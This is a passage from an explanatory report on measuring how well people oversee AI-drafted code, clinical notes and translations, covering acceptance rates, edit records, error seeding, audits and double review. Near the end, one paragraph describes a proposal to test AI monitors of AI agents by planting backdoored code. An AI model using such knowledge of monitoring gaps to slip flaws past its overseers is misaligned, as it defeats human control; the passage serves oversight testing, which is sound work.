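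Red Hat, a software company, later tried a stricter rule for Ansible Lightspeed, its tool for writing scripts that set up and manage computers. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, analysed 62,099 suggestions made to 3,910 returning users in 2023 and 2024. The users accepted 65.9% of them. Under the stricter rule, an acceptance counted only if the user

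- did not delete the suggestion afterwards;
- changed less than half of it;
- left the name of the module alone (the module is the ready-made command that the script runs).

This reduced the acceptance rate to 49.1%. About 70% of the drop came from suggestions that users accepted and then deleted. Sahoo and colleagues could not tell why, but one of their guesses is that the grey text was hard to review, so users accepted suggestions to read them properly.

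The stricter rule was a better measure of usefulness, but not of checking. Users edited the module name in 1,710 accepted suggestions. In 346 of these, they replaced a correct full name, such as "ansible.builtin.debug", with its short form, "debug", and the rule counted those as rejections. Users left another 24,811 suggestions unchanged, and the rule counted them all as successes, whether or not anyone had read them.

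### Accepting code in order to read it

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found that programmers often accept code before judging it. They asked 21 programmers to work on a task with Copilot for up to 20 minutes. Right afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled every short stretch with one of 12 activities, such as checking a suggestion or writing new code. The programmers dealt with 1,096 suggestions by one count in the paper and 1,024 by another, and accepted about a third.

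One of the activities was "deferring thought", which meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it but planning to do so later. The researchers counted 61 cases. Some programmers wanted to see the code in the editor's usual colours, which are easier to read than grey. Others were waiting for the rest of the code, because Copilot sometimes offered one line at a time, and a line could refer to a function that Copilot had not yet written.

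Programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted without checking first, but only 18% of those they had checked. They probably edited fewer of the checked suggestions because they had already rejected many of the bad ones. It would therefore be wrong to treat a higher edit rate as a sign that programmers took more care when accepting suggestions.

Deferred checking also distorts estimates of how long people spend on it. The usual estimate stops when the programmer accepts the suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues propose a correction:

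checking time = time before acceptance + time spent checking after acceptance

For deferred suggestions, this raised the average from 3.25 to 15.21 seconds and the median from 1.99 to 6.48 seconds. Programmers also rechecked some suggestions they had looked at before accepting, which raised the average for those from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds.

These figures depend on the programmers' own accounts of what they were thinking, and 11 of the 21 had never used Copilot before. The programmers checked 53% of the deferred suggestions immediately after accepting them. They may have checked some of the others later and forgotten the rest.

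An ordinary log has no labels for what a programmer was thinking, so an employer can't easily apply the correction. Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the suggestions that survive for a certain time, such as ten minutes. That gives people time to finish checking, but the count will include both good code that someone tested and code that nobody looked at.

A quick acceptance isn't always careless, because someone who was about to type the same line needs very little time to approve it. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers and found that they used Copilot in two ways. When they knew what they wanted to write, they looked for familiar patterns and could accept a suggestion in a fraction of a second. When they were unsure, they compared several suggestions and often ran the code.

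Acceptance also depends on habit. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company. Before a suggestion appeared, their model predicted whether the programmer would accept it, and was right 92% of the time on data with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. It relied mainly on the version of the editing software and how often the programmer had accepted suggestions before. The suggestion's length and similarity to the surrounding code made no significant difference. Length and similarity don't measure whether code is correct, so the programmers may still have been judging correctness. But a manager who compares two programmers' acceptance rates could easily be comparing their habits.

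Acceptance rates give some information about how engaged people are. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, gave students a coding tool that sometimes interrupted them with attention checks to measure their engagement. Students who accepted more suggestions with the Tab key did worse on these checks, and those who spent longer on suggestions did better. These are only correlations, and weaker programmers might both accept more code and find the checks harder.

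### Whole changes from coding agents

By 2025, coding agents could plan a task, edit several files and run tests before handing over the result. On GitHub, an agent can submit its work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project. The project's maintainers can discuss the changes, ask for revisions, and then either merge them or close the request.

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between February and April 2025. It compared them with 567 pull requests that the same developers made without the agent in the same 157 projects.

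| | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Share merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Share of merged requests with no revisions | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Median time to merge | 1.23 hours | 1.04 hours |

Maintainers merged about 46% of the Claude Code pull requests exactly as submitted, and they treated people's own code in much the same way. This isn't necessarily a sign of neglect, since they may have checked both kinds of code carefully, or neither.

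The study counted a pull request as unrevised if it contained a single commit, which is a saved set of changes. This leaves out anything done before submission, when the developer might have read the code, tested it and had Claude Code rewrite it five times. Extra commits don't prove that a person revised the code, since the agent could have written them. Of the revisions to Claude Code's work, 47.7% fixed bugs, but automatic tests rather than people may have found some of those bugs.

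Comments are another possible sign of review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, looked for them in 33,596 agent-written pull requests from popular GitHub projects:

| Recorded review | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| By AI agents only | 22.7% |
| By at least one person | 15.9% |

Maintainers can read a pull request and approve it without commenting, so Duma and colleagues warn against treating the first two rows as proof that nobody looked. They also found that, within the same projects, people took part in the recorded review of about the same share of agent-written pull requests (30.1%) as human-written ones (30.8%).

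In those projects, 25.9% of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% for human-written code. Most of the other comments were classed as "human review", a broad category that included detailed criticism of the code but also "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). So even a human comment may contain no judgement about whether the code works.

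When reviewers discuss AI code, they seem to discuss it at some length. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments on average than human ones, although projects merged all five agents' work faster. More discussion could mean closer review, or just worse code. Comment counts may also include comments by AI agents, which wrote 72% of the review comments that Duma and colleagues found on agents' pull requests.

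Rejections are no easier to interpret than acceptances. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and could attribute only 35.7% to a visible failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, and the remaining 33.1% had no clear reason for rejection. A team that counted every rejection as a caught error might overestimate the number of errors it caught by a factor of almost three.

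Some decisions may depend more on the project than on the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' attempts to fix performance problems. Projects that had previously merged no more than 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The study also compared 41 fixes by Copilot's agent that maintainers had merged without comment with 70 that they had closed without comment. The fixes in both groups had similar descriptions and changed similar amounts of code, but the merged ones came from projects with a higher past merge rate (77% against 45%). This doesn't prove that those projects approve everything, since they might give agents easier work or better instructions, but it does make a silent approval weak evidence that someone assessed that particular fix.

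Persistence can also be measured over the long term, by how often people change code after merging it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Rahman and Shihab's finding that people modify agent-written code less often than human-written code. When they do modify it, they are more often correcting a fault than adapting the code to a new need. A high survival rate can therefore coexist with errors that the original review missed. If someone fixes one of those errors three months later, the record of that review still shows the code as accepted unchanged.

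### Who found the hidden defects?

The pull-request studies can't give a catch rate because they don't identify every change that contained an error. Dissanayake and colleagues could measure one in their 2026 programming experiment because they planted the defects themselves. Each of the 36 participants did six short Python tasks using an agent that put its code directly into the file. The code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but had a hidden defect in the other two. Participants had to pass the checks before handing in their work, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functions.

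In one task, the agent had to calculate what each club member owed, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

The table shows how far participants got in the 71 tasks with a hidden defect.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
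| Did further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, the participant had done more than the compulsory checks. Nearly all of them would look diligent in a log that recorded whether people ran the code or questioned the agent. One participant said that once the tests and compulsory checks had passed, they "assumed the solution was correct". Another noticed that the supplied example did not test whether the code ignored capital letters, as it was supposed to, so they tested this themselves and the code failed.

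Participants' confidence did not help identify the failures. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they had not fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed the defect.

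Participants typed and deleted at similar rates whether or not they fixed the defect, but their successful attempts took longer and included more time without typing. Reading, rereading the requirements and thinking about unusual cases would all produce pauses like these.

Waiting for the agent to rewrite the code would also count as time without typing, so the repair may explain part of both differences. An organisation would need to separate the time before the discovery from the time after it, which the published averages don't do.

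Setting a minimum time for every review would also be a mistake, because extra time doesn't help much if the reviewer never thinks to test the right case. Participants fixed the refund defect in nine of 12 attempts and spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the task. In another task, the agent had written "<=" instead of "<" and so merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Only one of 12 participants fixed this, although they spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the task.

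Changes between the two halves of the experiment suggest the same thing. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first three tasks, and 18 of 35 after seeing how those solutions had performed. They did extra checks in about the same share of tasks (91.7% before and 91.4% after), but became more likely to recognise the defect. Practice, as well as the feedback, may account for some of the improvement.

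Skill probably mattered too. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who said they often used coding agents did no better than the rest.

A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the effect could easily be much smaller than it looks.

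The experiment was small, and its six defects differed so much in difficulty that the overall catch rate of 39% is a poor guide to how programmers perform in general. Real projects are also much larger than these exercises, and their errors may be harder to find. Still, the experiment is better evidence of how well people catch errors than acceptance rates are, because the researchers knew what was wrong with the code.

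### When the agent makes the corrections

Suppose a programmer tests billing code that an AI agent wrote, finds that it ignores refunds, and tells the agent to subtract them. The agent rewrites two lines. The programmer has caught an important error, but the count of human edits would be zero because the agent made the change.

Comparing the agent's first version with the final one would show the two changed lines, but not who noticed the problem. The change would look the same if an automatic test had failed and the agent had fixed the code without the programmer's involvement. Counting every change as a human correction would therefore credit people with fixes the software made on its own, while counting only the edits they typed would miss much of the the checking they did by telling the agent what to fix.

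The lower bound on the rate of escaped errors is the draft error rate minus the edited share. If 10% of an agent's changes contain errors and reviewers edit 4% by hand, the bound is 6%. But if reviewers also had the agent repair another 5%, the escaped error rate could be as low as 1%. The bound holds only if the edited share includes every repair that reviewers requested.

Tests and questions that find nothing wrong are harder to count because they don't lead to edits. A programmer who enters a charge and an equal refund, gets zero and accepts the code has done the right check. The edit record will be empty, though someone can see the test later if the tool saves it.

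Instructions can also produce many changes with very little oversight. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described long exchanges in which their replies were mostly "yes", "no" or a complaint that something had not worked and a request to fix it. The agent might rewrite hundreds of lines during such an exchange, and the edit distance would be large even if the person had read none of them.

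## Which kinds of edit are evidence of scrutiny?

An edit is good evidence of checking if the reviewer could not have made it by reading the draft alone. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described errors such as a note that gave a patient the transplant history of the patient's spouse. To correct that error, the clinician has to remember the visit or look at the record, because the sentence itself looks fine. By contrast, a participant in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), a study of people revising AI text to match their own style, changed "cozy" to "comfortable", which requires only an opinion about a word.

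The table sorts edits into five kinds by what they require of the reviewer.

| Kind of edit | Example | Could a reviewer make it without checking anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a fact | Removing the spouse's transplant from the patient's history | Seldom |
| Supplying something omitted | Adding that the patient has never had cancer | Sometimes |
| Changing how certain a claim sounds | "due to" becomes "likely due to" | Often |
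| Fixing language | Correcting a word ending | Usually |
| Expressing a preference | "cozy" becomes "comfortable" | Always |

Some factual errors, however, are visible in the draft itself. For example, a clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day). Anyone who knows the drug would see that "one pump" is wrong, but the 500 mg had to come from the record, the visit or a guess.

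A reviewer who adds information the draft omitted has usually compared the draft with another source, even if only their own memory. The exception is a stock sentence that the reviewer adds to every note.

People can correct the language of a text without being able to check it against the source. The editors in RAND's 1958 plan would have worked this way. *Post-editing quality* (Koponen and Salmi, 2017) mentions an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which 48 people corrected machine translations from English into Finnish without seeing the English.

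Deletions are especially hard to classify. A reviewer may cut a sentence because it is false or because the note is too long, and the final text looks the same either way.

### What clinicians change in AI-drafted notes

For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, researchers at the University of California, Irvine sorted by hand the edits that clinicians made to 200 notes. AI scribes from two companies had drafted the notes for 73 clinicians in 33 specialties between September 2024 and August 2025. A program compared each draft with the final version word by word and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements.

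The researchers grouped these changes into 713 edit units. A unit is the shortest run of whole sentences that contains a change, together with any changes that touch or overlap it. Eight doctoral students then assigned each unit every code that applied from a set of 11. The table shows seven of the codes.

| What the edit concerned | Example | Share of edit units |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | "EEG not done" deleted | 40.0% |
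| Symptoms | "Cramping" becomes "Cramping at night" | 30.3% |
| Medication | "Keppra one pump BID" becomes "Keppra 500 mg BID" | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | "epilepsy" becomes "refractory focal epilepsy" | 25.9% |
| Everyday or technical wording | "pain" becomes "myalgia" | 7.2% |
| Certainty | "due to" becomes "likely due to" | 4.1% |
| Courtesy and rapport | "It was a pleasure to see" the patient added | 3.1% |

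Clinicians changed clinical content far more often than wording or tone, but these edits did not necessarily correct clinical errors, because the codes record only the subject of an edit. One clinician replaced "Lexapro" with "escitalopram", the generic name for the same drug. The medication code covers changes of name, so this edit probably counts towards the 27.3% for medication. There was also no code for shortening or moving text, so deleting a repeated mention of a blood test would probably count towards the 40% for tests and orders.

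The coders often disagreed, too. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The average kappa across pairs of coders was 0.568, which the researchers call moderate; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two coders each applied the symptom code to 30% of the units, they would agree on 58% of units by chance, and a kappa of 0.568 would mean they agreed on about 82%. The coders settled their differences by discussion, but the small gap between medication and diagnoses could easily have been reversed. The gap between 40.0% for orders and 4.1% for certainty is probably too large for disagreement to explain.

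A bigger problem for measuring oversight is that the researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited. If a clinician signed a draft with the wrong dose and changed nothing, that note could not enter the sample. The study also could not detect errors that remained in the edited notes, because the researchers had no recordings of the visits and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. Clinicians edited medication information in 195 units, but the drafts could have contained 150 medication errors or 600, so this count does not show what share of the errors clinicians caught.

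### Why clinicians make these edits

Interviews by the same group at Irvine help to explain what the codes leave out. In January and February 2026, the group spoke to 30 clinicians, mostly frequent users of one AI scribe, and showed them examples of edits to interpret. The most common reason for editing, which 26 gave, was to make the note look professional and quick to read. Twenty-five talked about making notes precise and complete enough for their specialty, 25 about billing, legal protection and matching claims to the evidence, and 17 about correcting errors.

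These figures are counts of people, so they don't show how often each reason leads to an edit. Still, they are a reason not to read the high share of clinical content in the coded edits as a record of errors caught. A neurosurgeon said that an insurer may want to see a certain number of weeks of physical therapy before it approves an operation, so the note has to state the number clearly. In the coding study, adding that number would count as clinical content. The surgeon must have known it or looked it up, which is evidence of some checking, but the reason for checking was the insurer's rule.

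Changes of certainty are particularly ambiguous, because clinicians can add the word "likely" for at least three reasons:

- The clinician said "possibly" during the visit and the software wrote the diagnosis as definite. Restoring the doubt is then a factual correction.
- The evidence doesn't support the claim. In one of the coded notes, a clinician changed a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, to a suspected drug reaction after a blood test came back negative.
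- The clinician always writes that way. One said that they learned early on to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling it out, as legal protection.

The first two kinds of edit require the clinician to compare the draft with something. The third could be a reflex, and the edited text alone often won't show whether it was.

Jeong and colleagues studied edits to notes from 30,000 visits and propose a classification that comes closer to recording what the reviewer did. They split the changes into "atomic edits", each the smallest change with a single reason behind it. For each edit, they ask whether it changed clinical content and, if so, whether the information given to the software supported the change. They also ask whether clinicians in general would want the edit or whether it reflects one person's preference.

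They want to pick edits that are suitable for training AI models, so they discard clinical changes that the software's input doesn't support, because a model trained on those might learn to make things up. But some of the discarded edits are among the most valuable for judging oversight. A clinician who adds a recent test result that the software never received has clearly used outside knowledge, provided the result is real.

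Sorting edits this way is slow. When Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners to check the classification of 25 edits, 75 judgements took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. An AI model can do it faster, but its reliability depends on the question. The model they tested agreed with the experts on 75% of edits when judging whether the content was clinical, and on 78% in one test of whether the input supported the change. It agreed on only 52% when judging whether an edit was a personal preference, which is about chance. The experts were unanimous on that question for just 64% of edits. All these edits were partly artificial, because the same AI model had made them by adjusting draft hospital summaries to match what clinicians had written.

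### Correct edits and necessary edits

Koponen and Salmi judged separately whether each edited word was correct and whether it was necessary, and an edit can easily be one without the other. An edit was correct if the new wording was grammatical and had the right meaning. It was necessary if the machine's wording had to change for the sentence to be understandable, grammatical and accurate.

In their pilot, five translation students edited the same Finnish machine translation of a 385-word BBC page about how to send in material. They were told to keep as much of the machine's wording as possible and to change sentence structure only where the meaning was wrong or unclear. Together, they changed 679 of 1,715 words.

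| | Necessary | Unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 377 | 235 |
| Incorrect | 20 | 36 |

The other 11 words each had several changes, only some of them necessary. Koponen and Salmi report that 34% of the edits were unnecessary, which corresponds to the 235 edits that replaced correct text with other correct text. Including the 36 edits that turned correct text into an error raises the figure to 40%. Only 56% of the edited words were successful repairs, even though the students had been told to edit lightly.

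The 20 failed repairs can still be evidence of scrutiny. The BBC promised on its page to publish readers' names "unless you ask us not to", and the machine translation was roughly "except if you ask us to be". All five students changed this phrase. One produced an ungrammatical version, but that student had still noticed the problem.

Some edits that look like serious work were mostly matters of taste. About 80% of word order changes were unnecessary, because Finnish word order is fairly free. Another 70% of the deletions were unnecessary too, and many of these removed pronouns that Finnish allows but doesn't need. By contrast, 84% of the insertions were necessary. An organisation might therefore learn something by counting insertions and deletions separately, which software can do automatically.

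The proportions depend on which system produced the draft, though. The full study, *A product and process analysis of post-editor corrections* (Koponen, Salmi and Nikulin, 2019), analysed 33 students' edits to output from three kinds of translation system. Correct but unnecessary changes made up 26% of the edits to the statistical system's output, 35% for the neural system and 61% for the system based on hand-written rules. The same students edited output from all three, so a sudden rise in unnecessary edits may come more from new software than from fussier reviewers.

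Two of the researchers assessed each edit in most of the texts. They agreed on correctness 95% of the time and on necessity 90% of the time. This agreement is high, but the text was short and general, with a known original. A reader of a clinical note would have to decide whether "cramping at night" was a necessary change without having heard the patient.

### When editors know who wrote the draft

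People can edit the same text more or less depending on who they think wrote it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people with a background in computing to edit abstracts. Some received the published abstracts of 45 papers, and others received versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. Half of each group knew whether a person or an AI system had written the text. Editors could check the abstract against the extracts, which were on the screen.

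Three reviewers then compared each edited abstract with the published one without knowing where it came from. An abstract was accepted if at least two of them scored it above the midpoint of the scale. Editors could earn a $15 bonus for an accepted abstract.

| Abstract | Average characters changed | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source not disclosed | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
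| AI-written, source not disclosed | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 211 | 77.3% |

Editors who didn't know the source changed the AI text less than the human text. They also rated the AI text as more readable, and they edited abstracts less when they found them readable. Editors with doctorates, however, changed the AI text more.

People did not edit more heavily when they knew that an AI system wrote the draft. The average edit distance was 211 characters when they knew and 245 when they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. One editor who knew the source said in an interview that they always double-check AI text because it can contain invented facts. If others did the same and found nothing wrong, their extra checking would not appear in the edit distance.

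The group that edited the least had the highest acceptance rate, although its lead over the other AI group was not statistically significant (p = 0.081). The amount of editing is therefore a poor guide to which group of editors did better. Among the AI-written abstracts, however, reviewers were more likely to accept those that had been edited more.

Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, used keystroke records from 869 of these editing sessions to test whether editing improved the writing. They scored the text before and after on 25 features in five groups, such as how clearly the sentences showed who did what and how well one sentence led to the next. Editing made the AI abstracts more concise but less clear about who did what. No other group of features changed significantly for either kind of abstract.

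Editors tended to improve the weakest passages and to make the strongest ones worse. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because a passage with an extreme score is likely to score closer to the average after almost any change. The scores measure style, so they can't show whether editors caught factual errors.

Knowing the source also affected the kind of edit. Among people with a master's degree or higher, those who knew that a text was AI-written did less restructuring and replaced more words and phrases instead, a shift of about 16 to 19 percentage points. With human-written text, disclosure had the opposite effect. Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI writing. Whatever the cause, a hospital that started labelling its drafts as AI-written could see a different mix of edits without any change in the drafts or in how well clinicians checked them.

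### Weighting edits by severity

Some necessary edits matter far more than others, so translation agencies weight each error by its severity. *Preliminary Stage*, part of a guide to a scoring system called MQM, sets the default weights at 0 for a neutral issue, 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for the most severe. The European Parliament uses 50 for minor errors, which don't affect whether readers can use or understand the text; 150 for major errors, which do; and 1,500 for critical errors, which make the text unfit for use.

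Both systems score the errors in a translation. The same weights could be applied to the errors that a reviewer repairs:

severity-weighted edit score = (1 × minor errors repaired) + (5 × major errors repaired) + (25 × critical errors repaired)

Preference edits score zero. In a clinic, correcting a daily dose of methotrexate to a weekly one would be a critical repair and score 25, while a warmer greeting would add nothing. Suppose three reviewers each check 50 drafts:

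| Reviewer | Preference edits | Minor repairs | Major repairs | Critical repairs | Total edits | Score with MQM weights | Score with Parliament weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 25 | 1,500 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 30 | 900 |
| C | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 6 | 300 |

Reviewer C made the most edits but has the lowest score under both systems, which seems right. The order of A and B depends on the weights. A critical error counts five times as much as a major one under MQM, and ten times as much under the Parliament's system. A hospital would have to decide how many confusing sentences are as bad as one dangerous dose, and its choice could change which reviewer scores highest.

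The score should also go down when a reviewer introduces an error. Changing a correct "weekly" to "daily" should lower the score by 25 points. To apply that rule, someone has to know which version is right, so the score can't come from the edit log alone.

A larger limitation is that the score still counts only what reviewers changed. Reviewer A repaired one critical error, and A's score is 25 whether that was the only one in the 50 drafts or there were three others that reached patients.

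Dividing the score by the number of edits would discourage needless changes, but it could reward people who miss errors. In Koponen and Salmi's pilot, the student who edited least had the highest share of edits that were both correct and necessary, at 64%. The same student also accounted for more than half of all the necessary corrections that students missed.

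## What must be added to edit records to test oversight?

To judge a reviewer, an organisation needs to know how many errors the drafts contained, and more edit records of the same kind won't provide that number. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, describe the same problem in quality control, where one inspector's counts can't reveal the defect rate no matter how many items the inspector checks.

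An organisation can estimate the missing number by planting errors, having someone else check a sample, or having two people review the same drafts.

### Planting errors

Programmers have used seeded errors since the 1970s. They borrowed the idea from radar stations, where operators spent whole shifts watching for aircraft that almost never came. Artificial aircraft on the screen kept the operators alert and let the stations count how many each operator noticed.

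To test the review of AI drafts, evaluators take drafts that an expert has confirmed to be correct and change one detail in each, such as a dose or a date. They put these drafts in the normal queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. They then check whether each planted error is gone, not just whether the draft was edited.

Suppose reviewers repair 28 of 40 seeded errors. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. If they also repaired 35 natural errors over the same period, then

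natural errors in the drafts ≈ natural errors repaired ÷ catch rate = 35 ÷ 0.70 = 50

so about 15 natural errors escaped. With the catch rates at the two ends of the interval, the number would be about 29 or 8. Someone also has to separate real repairs from other edits to arrive at the figure of 35.

The estimate assumes that seeded and natural errors are equally hard to find. If reviewers caught only half of the natural errors, their 35 repairs would mean they had missed another 35, instead of 15.

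The choice of seeded errors can change the result a lot. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A test without omissions would have made the systems look better. Litvak notes that nobody knows how this mix of errors compares with the mix in real papers.

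Calculating a separate catch rate for each type of error helps. Suppose reviewers caught 19 of 20 seeded wrong facts and nine of 20 seeded omissions. If their 35 natural repairs fixed 17 wrong facts and 18 omissions, the drafts originally contained about 18 wrong facts and 40 omissions. Reviewers therefore missed about 23 errors, although their overall catch rate for seeded errors is still 70%.

Edit records also need to include the severity of each error. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites a test by Gertz and colleagues in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 radiology reports, while attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. The errors included spelling mistakes as well as omissions and confusions of left and right, so these rates combine errors that could harm a patient with some that probably could not.

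The test should also include correct drafts, to show how often reviewers change them. Litvak did not measure false positives, and a system that flagged every sentence could have caught nearly everything.

Seeding drafts with errors can change how people review them. Reviewers who know about the seeding may look harder than usual, and seeding also makes errors more common. If 1% of 4,000 drafts contain a natural error, adding 40 seeded errors doubles the rate. People tend to miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without seeding.

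No planted error should reach a patient or a customer. The test is safest in a separate copy of the system that can't send messages or change real records. If the test has to run in the live system, the software should hold each draft containing a planted error after the reviewer approves it, restore the correct text and tell the reviewer immediately. A clinician who isn't told might remember a false dose and act on it later. Someone should also check the list of planted errors against everything that went out that day. Errors that could kill someone, such as a daily dose of methotrexate, belong only in the separate copy.

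*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies where AI monitors check most of the work of AI agents and pass possible problems to people. The company would plant flaws, such as code with a hidden way into its systems, and measure the share that neither the monitors nor the staff catch. Testing the whole process matters because people review only about one transcript in every one to two million, by one of the paper's estimates. But if 30 of 100 flaws got through, the company could not tell whether people had approved them or never seen them unless it also recorded how many reached a person.

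### Auditing drafts and final versions

In an independent audit, someone who did not do the first review compares a random sample of drafts with their final versions. The auditor needs the same evidence the reviewer had, such as the patient's record or a recording of the visit. For each pair, the auditor notes whether the draft contained an error that matters, whether that error remains in the final version, and whether the reviewer introduced a new one.

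Suppose an auditor checks 300 pairs and finds errors in 30 drafts. Reviewers repaired 24 of these. The draft error rate is 10%, the catch rate is 80% (with a 95% interval of about 63% to 90%), and 2% of the final versions contain an unrepaired error.

The audit sample has to include drafts that nobody edited. If reviewers edited 48 of 300 drafts and all six errors they missed were in the other 252, an auditor who checked only the edited drafts would conclude that reviewers had corrected every error.

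If a random sample of n final versions contains no errors, error rates up to about 3 ÷ n remain plausible. When a share p of all final versions contains an error, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n.

| Final versions audited, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 100 | about 3% |
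| 300 | about 1% |
| 1,500 | about 0.2% |

A clinic that sends 2,000 replies a month and finds no errors in 50 of them could still be sending about 120 faulty ones.

The main burden is expert time. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, auditing 300 notes would take 22.5 hours, though it might take longer because the auditor did not attend the visits. If only 1% of drafts were faulty, the auditor would have to read about 4,000 drafts, over 300 hours, to find 40 natural errors. Seeding supplies 40 errors without this search, but only an audit can estimate how often the drafts are wrong.

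Auditors also miss errors and disagree about them. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), three experienced emergency physicians rated discharge notes. Their agreement was 0.62 on conciseness but only 0.39 on correctness, where 1 is perfect agreement. An organisation should therefore write down what counts as a significant error and have a second auditor check part of the sample.

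In Taylor and colleagues' error survey at Davis, the physicians who used the AI scribe also rated its notes, so the survey was not an independent audit. A physician who overlooked an invented symptom while reviewing a note could easily overlook it again in the survey.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that when AI companies check random samples of AI-generated work, they could record what kind of human review the work had, how much AI systems helped with that review, how severe each defect was, and how long it took to find. Some errors only become apparent in use, so work from June will look better than work from January if both are assessed in July. A fair comparison allows the same amount of time for errors to appear in both.

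### Two reviewers for the same drafts

In double review, two people review the same drafts without seeing each other's changes, and someone then compares the errors they found. This method doesn't require planting errors in the drafts.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds ten, and six are the same. The first reviewer found six of the second reviewer's ten errors, or 60%. If the first reviewer found 60% of all the errors, then 12 is 60% of the total, and the total is 20. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces this calculation to the mathematician George Pólya:

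total errors ≈ (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) ÷ errors in common = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

The two reviewers found 16 different errors between them, and both missed about four others. Weisstein's *Proofreading Mistakes* estimates the number missed by multiplying the number of errors only one reviewer found by the number only the other found, then dividing by the number both found: (6 × 4) ÷ 6 = 4.

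With so few errors, the estimate is fragile. If the reviewers had five errors in common instead of six, the estimate would be seven missed errors, and if they had seven in common, it would be about two. Klazar proves that the formula becomes reliable as the number of errors grows, but the guarantee is very cautious. For reviewers who catch 60% and 50% of errors, it requires more than 25,000 errors to ensure that the estimate is within 20% of the truth 95% of the time. The formula usually needs fewer errors than that to be this accurate, but 20 is too few.

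Shared blind spots are a bigger problem, because they make the estimate too low. Suppose the drafts also contain ten omissions that neither reviewer notices. The reviewers still find 12 and ten errors with six in common, so the formula still gives a total of 20, with four missed. But there are actually 30 errors, and both reviewers missed 14 of them. The estimate is also too low, though by less, whenever some errors are easier to see than others. Both reviewers find the easy ones, so the overlap is large and each seems to have found most of the errors.

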